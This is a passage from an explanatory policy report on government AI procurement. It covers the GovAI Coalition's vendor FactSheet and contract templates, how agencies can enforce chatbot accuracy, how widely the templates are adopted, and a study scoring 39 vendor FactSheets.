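Suppose the chatbot's vendor answers the FactSheet question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" by writing that 92% of the chatbot's answers are accurate. But the figure describes past performance, probably on test questions that the vendor chose. If the figure is false and the contract never mentions the FactSheet, the agency may have to rely on general law about misleading statements.

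If the agency is running an RFP, its expert will ask how the vendor measured accuracy and how much it varies with the data. The vendor might then reveal that the 92% applies only to questions in English and that accuracy in Spanish is 81%. For a performance score of five, the coalition expects comprehensive metrics, clear justifications and better performance than other vendors. A basic explanation and average performance earn a three. The score can decide which vendor wins, but it doesn't oblige that vendor to keep the chatbot accurate.

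The contract can create that duty, depending on its wording. Under DC's addendum, the vendor confirms that its FactSheet accurately represents the system, so a false accuracy figure of 92% would be a breach. The vendor must also report the chatbot's accuracy, but the addendum sets no minimum. If accuracy falls to 80% after launch and the vendor reports the drop, it has met its duty to report.

DC could still act, because the vendor has also promised that the system is suitable for its intended use, and DC can end the contract if it decides that changes to the FactSheet make the system unserviceable. But the two sides could be left arguing about whether 80% is good enough, after residents have already received wrong answers.

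An agency can avoid much of this argument by putting a number in the contract. It could require the chatbot to answer at least 90% of a set of test questions correctly in both English and Spanish. Caseworkers could write the questions and grade the answers every three months, and the agency could withhold payment if the chatbot failed and the vendor didn't fix it within ten days. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement similarly tells agencies to document how they will measure performance so that DC can hold vendors to "specific performance outcomes."

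### If a vendor refuses

An agency has the most power over vendors before it chooses one. It can make the FactSheet and the contract terms minimum requirements in the RFP and reject any vendor that doesn't accept them. DC says it will not agree to license terms that conflict with its addendum. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states require a vendor fact sheet both to win a contract and to renew it. The renewal requirement matters because some contracts last a decade or more, and the product may change a lot in that time.

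Refusing to buy works best when another vendor offers a suitable product. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* web page lists the coalition's agreement among its model terms but warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. An agency can avoid this by giving up less important terms. For the welfare chatbot, I would keep the accuracy target, the right to shut the chatbot down and the duty to report changes to the model. The agency could accept a longer deadline for updating the FactSheet or a narrower duty to cover legal claims.

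Sometimes a vendor can't answer a question because it built its product on another company's model. A chatbot vendor, for example, may not know what data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The agency can instead run a small pilot and measure the chatbot's accuracy itself. DC's purchasing rules allow a special pilot procurement for testing new technology before a larger purchase.

The agency has less power when a vendor adds AI to software that staff already depend on. DC prepares by requiring a notification clause in all its solicitations for services and information technology, including those that don't ask for AI. The vendor must disclose any AI it adds during the contract. If new or previously undisclosed AI materially affects how the product works, its risks or the vendor's performance of the contract, DC can order the vendor to stop using it until DC approves. DC can also treat a failure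 to disclose AI as grounds for ending the contract. Without such a clause, an agency may have to wait until renewal to negotiate.

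## How widely are the templates used, and how informative are vendors' answers?

More than 900 government agencies have joined the coalition, but its figures don't show how many have adopted a template. The evidence about vendors' answers is better, because researchers have scored 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, but over half of the FactSheets included no results on how well the product worked.

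### How many agencies have joined

The GovAI Coalition had over 400 members from over 150 agencies when it released the templates in March 2024 (GovAI Coalition, 2024). By August 2025, it reported over 2,500 members from over 850 agencies. The latest figures, from Government Technology in April 2026, are more than 3,000 members from more than 900 agencies in several countries. *A California Strategy to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Public Service Delivery* (Brymner, 2026) gives a lower figure of over 750 agencies for the same month, possibly because it counts only state and local agencies.

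These figures are weak evidence of what the agencies do. Joining takes a registration form, and the average agency has only about three members. Adopting the AI Policy, requiring the FactSheet and using the contract terms are all separate decisions.

From the start, agencies could join the coalition without formally adopting its templates. In slides for a December 2023 meeting, the GovAI Coalition (2023) planned for members to vote on the FactSheet and then say publicly that they expected vendors to complete it. Formal adoption by each agency was "optional." Vendors would hear that over 100 agencies wanted the form, even if none of them required it for a purchase.

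### How many have adopted a template

A poll in the same slides found that 9.1% of respondents had an AI policy, 45.5% were drafting one and 45.5% planned to. The slides don't give the number of respondents, but the percentages match one, five and five out of 11, so the poll may have covered only 11 agencies. It came three months before the templates, so it shows how many agencies needed a policy rather than how many used the coalition's.

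In August 2025 the coalition reported that members had created policies "based on the templates," but it didn't say how many, so it isn't clear whether the coalition met its first-year goal of 100 adopting agencies. It asks agencies to upload their finished policies to a shared repository, so it could probably count them.

Kuehnert and colleagues write that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations use the FactSheet, citing a 2024 article. The second figure may be the number of coalition members. The first is hard to reconcile with the 50 or so FactSheets that the coalition had collected by August 2025, unless many vendors send the form to agencies without submitting it to the AI Registry.

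California gives a rough idea of how common AI policies are. Brymner found that 12 of the state's 58 counties and six of its 25 largest cities had published one. Only four of these governments had also published an inventory of their AI systems, which the AI Governance Handbook tells agencies to do. Some of the policies may not have been influenced by the coalition, and other agencies may have policies they haven't published. Still, most large local governments in the coalition's home state had no public AI policy more than two years after the templates came out. Brymner's interviewees thought that smaller cities were even less likely to have one, because they lack the staff and money.

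Brymner also interviewed 15 people, mostly local government staff, between February and April 2026. Small vendors told him that agencies still ask for different kinds of information, which favors large companies with staff to handle the paperwork. The FactSheet was supposed to make these requests consistent, so the complaints suggest that most agencies probably don't require it.

### Two governments that use the coalition's text

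Washington, DC, borrowed many of the coalition's questions for bidders and probably adapted its draft contract terms. DC's most important change was to make vendors confirm in the contract that their FactSheets are accurate, which gives DC a remedy if the answers are false.

San José also uses the templates, but it led the writing of them, so its use is weaker evidence of whether they suit other agencies. In April 2026 the city approved an updated framework for managing AI and data across its departments, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*.

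San José's largest public-sector union wants protections that go beyond the template policy's principle of helping staff learn to use AI. In March 2026, it proposed barring the city from using AI to replace workers, StateScoop reports. Other agencies that adopt the policy could face similar demands, since local government is the most heavily unionized part of the US economy.

Adopting a policy doesn't guarantee that departments will follow it. One of Brymner's interviewees said their unit had only "soft power" over other departments and no way to enforce its guidance. The coalition's template lets the executive office step in, but that works only if the city manager is willing to.

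### The AI Contract Hub and buying without a bid

In February 2025, the coalition launched the AI Contract Hub with Pavilion, which runs a platform for sharing government contracts. Andrews (2025), in *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*, says the Hub aims to simplify AI purchases for local, state and federal agencies. Agencies can search it for free. According to Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*, they can use what they find to prepare their own requests for bids or to "piggyback" (buy under a contract another government has already negotiated). By August 2025, coalition members had submitted over 100 contracts, and the Hub offered over 50.

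Piggybacking on another agency's contract saves a small agency months of work. One of Brymner's interviewees described a contract in preparation under which several agencies would pay the same rates and others could join later. But an agency that piggybacks doesn't run its own RFP, which is its best chance to demand a FactSheet and set terms. It may benefit from the Vendor Agreement if the first agency attached it, but otherwise it has to negotiate any AI terms itself. The coalition doesn't report how many of the Hub's contracts include the coalition's terms.

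Ordinary contracts may not offer much transparency. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed 215 state AI contracts and found that 5.3% of their provisions concerned transparency. A contract with 19 provisions would match that share if one concerned transparency, whether that provision was strong or weak. The analysis didn't test the coalition's terms, so it can't show whether they work better.

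AI also reaches agencies without a competitive bid for a particular system. Every agency employee Brymner interviewed described giving staff general access to tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, with broad guidance and few limits on their use. Interviewees also said that vendors often drive purchases, and one described agencies as "inundated with vendor pitches." An adviser to agencies told him that many don't ask enough about what AI developers do with the data staff enter. The handbook's AI Review covers purchases without an RFP, but only if someone tells the chief AI officer about them. These accounts don't show how much AI agencies buy this way.

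### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that aren't public. They scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. A score of one means the vendor disclosed little or nothing useful, two means partial information and three means substantive detail. Two researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the answers are true.

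Vendors did best on explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets scoring a three. On training data, 22 scored a one, ten a two and seven a three. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images." Even the vendors that scored a two rarely said where the data came from or which populations it covered, which an agency would need to know to judge whether the product suits its residents.

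Vendors' answers about performance were worse. The researchers report in their detailed results that 21 FactSheets gave no performance results, although their summary puts the number with the lowest score at 22. No FactSheet got a three. Of the 21, 18 mentioned a metric without giving a number.

Two vendors' answers about chatbots for government staff show the difference between a score of one and a score of two. The first vendor wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. The second reported a precision of 79.5% and a target of 90%. The second answer is much more useful because the vendor gave a number and disclosed that the product wasn't yet good enough to meet its target. But the vendor didn't explain how many questions it used or who graded the chatbot's answers.

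The second vendor also uses "precision" differently from the coalition's guide to metrics, to mean answers that are correct and address the question. Its 79.5% may therefore not be comparable with another vendor's precision. No vendor in the study reported results on a public dataset, which would have made comparison easier.

Some vendors gave answers that did not address the questions on the form. In response to the performance question, one reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That may matter to a department, but a tool that saves time can still put false statements in the reports.

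One vendor of writing software scored a three on training data for explaining that it trains on a sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details. From that answer, an agency whose employees use the free version at work would learn that their text could end up in the training data.

### How far to trust the study

The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, volunteered for the coalition, attended its weekly meetings with vendors, and presented early findings at its summit. This gave them access to documents and people that outsiders would struggle to reach. It may also have made them more sympathetic to the coalition, and they argue that the thin answers are not best understood as a flaw in its template. But the scores come from an outside organization's rubric and reflect poorly on the FactSheet, so the partnership doesn't seem to have softened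 the main result.

The choice of FactSheets matters more, because the study's percentages may not apply to the FactSheets that agencies receive with bids. The vendors in the study had chosen to take part in the coalition, and others might disclose even less. But vendors may be more guarded when writing for a public registry than when answering a city that is about to award a contract. The study doesn't compare the two.

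The researchers also had to use some judgment in applying the rubric, because its authors designed it for AI documentation in general rather than for this form. They had to decide which of the FactSheet's 23 questions belonged under each heading, and other choices could have changed some scores. Those choices probably wouldn't have improved the performance scores much, though, because it's easy to check whether a vendor gave numbers.

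### Why vendors leave things out

The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors worried that public records laws would let competitors see their answers. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, the federal records law. Another said the company wouldn't want to reveal its methods because "that's our edge." Small companies without legal staff were especially worried.

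Vendors also said they couldn't disclose details of models they get from other companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some interviewees suggested that the FactSheet include standard options for common models, so that vendors wouldn't each have to describe the same model.

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A vendor that uses GPT-4 may be unable to describe the training data, but it can test its own chatbot on 200 questions and report how many the chatbot answered correctly. Publishing that result wouldn't reveal how the chatbot works, but it might help a competitor's sales team. If rivals can write just "high accuracy," a vendor that admits to 79.5% may look worse. The coalition does little to change this incentive, because its review of FactSheets mainly checks whether they are complete.

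Making the form compulsory might not be enough. Vendors already have to complete one to join the coalition, yet many left questions blank or gave broken links when asked about their responsible AI strategy. Brymner describes a similar problem in California, where a 2023 law required state agencies to report their high-risk AI systems and the resulting inventory listed none.

More specific questions might make vendors' answers more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits to use set measures. One is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The Coalition could similarly use the FactSheet to ask vendors for the number of test questions, who wrote them and the share the system answered correctly. A vendor could still refuse to answer, but the refusal would be obvious.

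### What people want from the form

Many of the vendors interviewed saw the FactSheet as a way to show off their products. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry, which makes sense because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Some buyers also wanted something like a sales document. One agency employee didn't care how the AI worked, only how it would solve the problem.

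Agencies also wanted to judge whether a product was good enough to buy, and most of the vendors said they would support tougher evaluation. The coalition gave the same purpose in its 2024 open letter, saying the form provides evidence that a system is safe and meets an agency's needs. This purpose conflicts with advertising, because an agency most needs to know about the weaknesses a vendor would rather not publish.

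The third purpose was to build trust over time. An agency employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. The two sides could then work on the problem together.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that this third purpose is the most realistic. They want agencies to treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to judge quality through audits, pilots and other tests. For example, if a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process," the agency can ask who does the reviews and what they look for. The researchers also asked interviewees about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval," with higher tiers for better FactSheets. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone.

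A co-author's summary, TechBetter's *New research*, goes further by telling agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, rather than by whether it lets them assess the product. It also advises vendors to show that they would be good partners and would share more as the relationship grows.

### Can a conversation help an agency compare bids?

The researchers are right that vendors' current answers can't support a serious technical evaluation. They have less evidence that conversations would produce better answers, because they measured what vendors wrote and didn't follow purchases to see what vendors disclosed later. Their evidence for conversations comes mostly from interviews with people who already take part in the coalition.

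It also works better when an agency is exploring the market than when it is running a competitive bid. An agency exploring the market can talk to a vendor for months. In a competitive bid, it has to compare several vendors on the same criteria, and purchasing rules often restrict private discussions with bidders. A vendor would have good reason to complain if a competitor got a call to clear up a vague answer and it didn't. Brymner notes that government purchasing already tends to favor companies with existing contracts, and trust built over years can add to their advantage.

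Another risk of waiting is that a vendor that promises to share its test results later may have little reason to do so once it has the contract. TechBetter's advice not to expect everything at the start seems too generous for facts that would decide a purchase. An agency can let a small company keep its prompts secret and still insist on seeing how often its product is wrong before buying it.

Agencies can ask follow-up questions and still compare bids fairly. The expert who questions bidders under the coalition's protocol could send them all the same follow-up questions in writing. The agency could then test the leading products itself. Some of Brymner's interviewees described "bake-offs," in which an agency tries several tools before choosing one. For the welfare chatbot, the agency could give every finalist the same test, written by caseworkers, that it plans to use under the contract.
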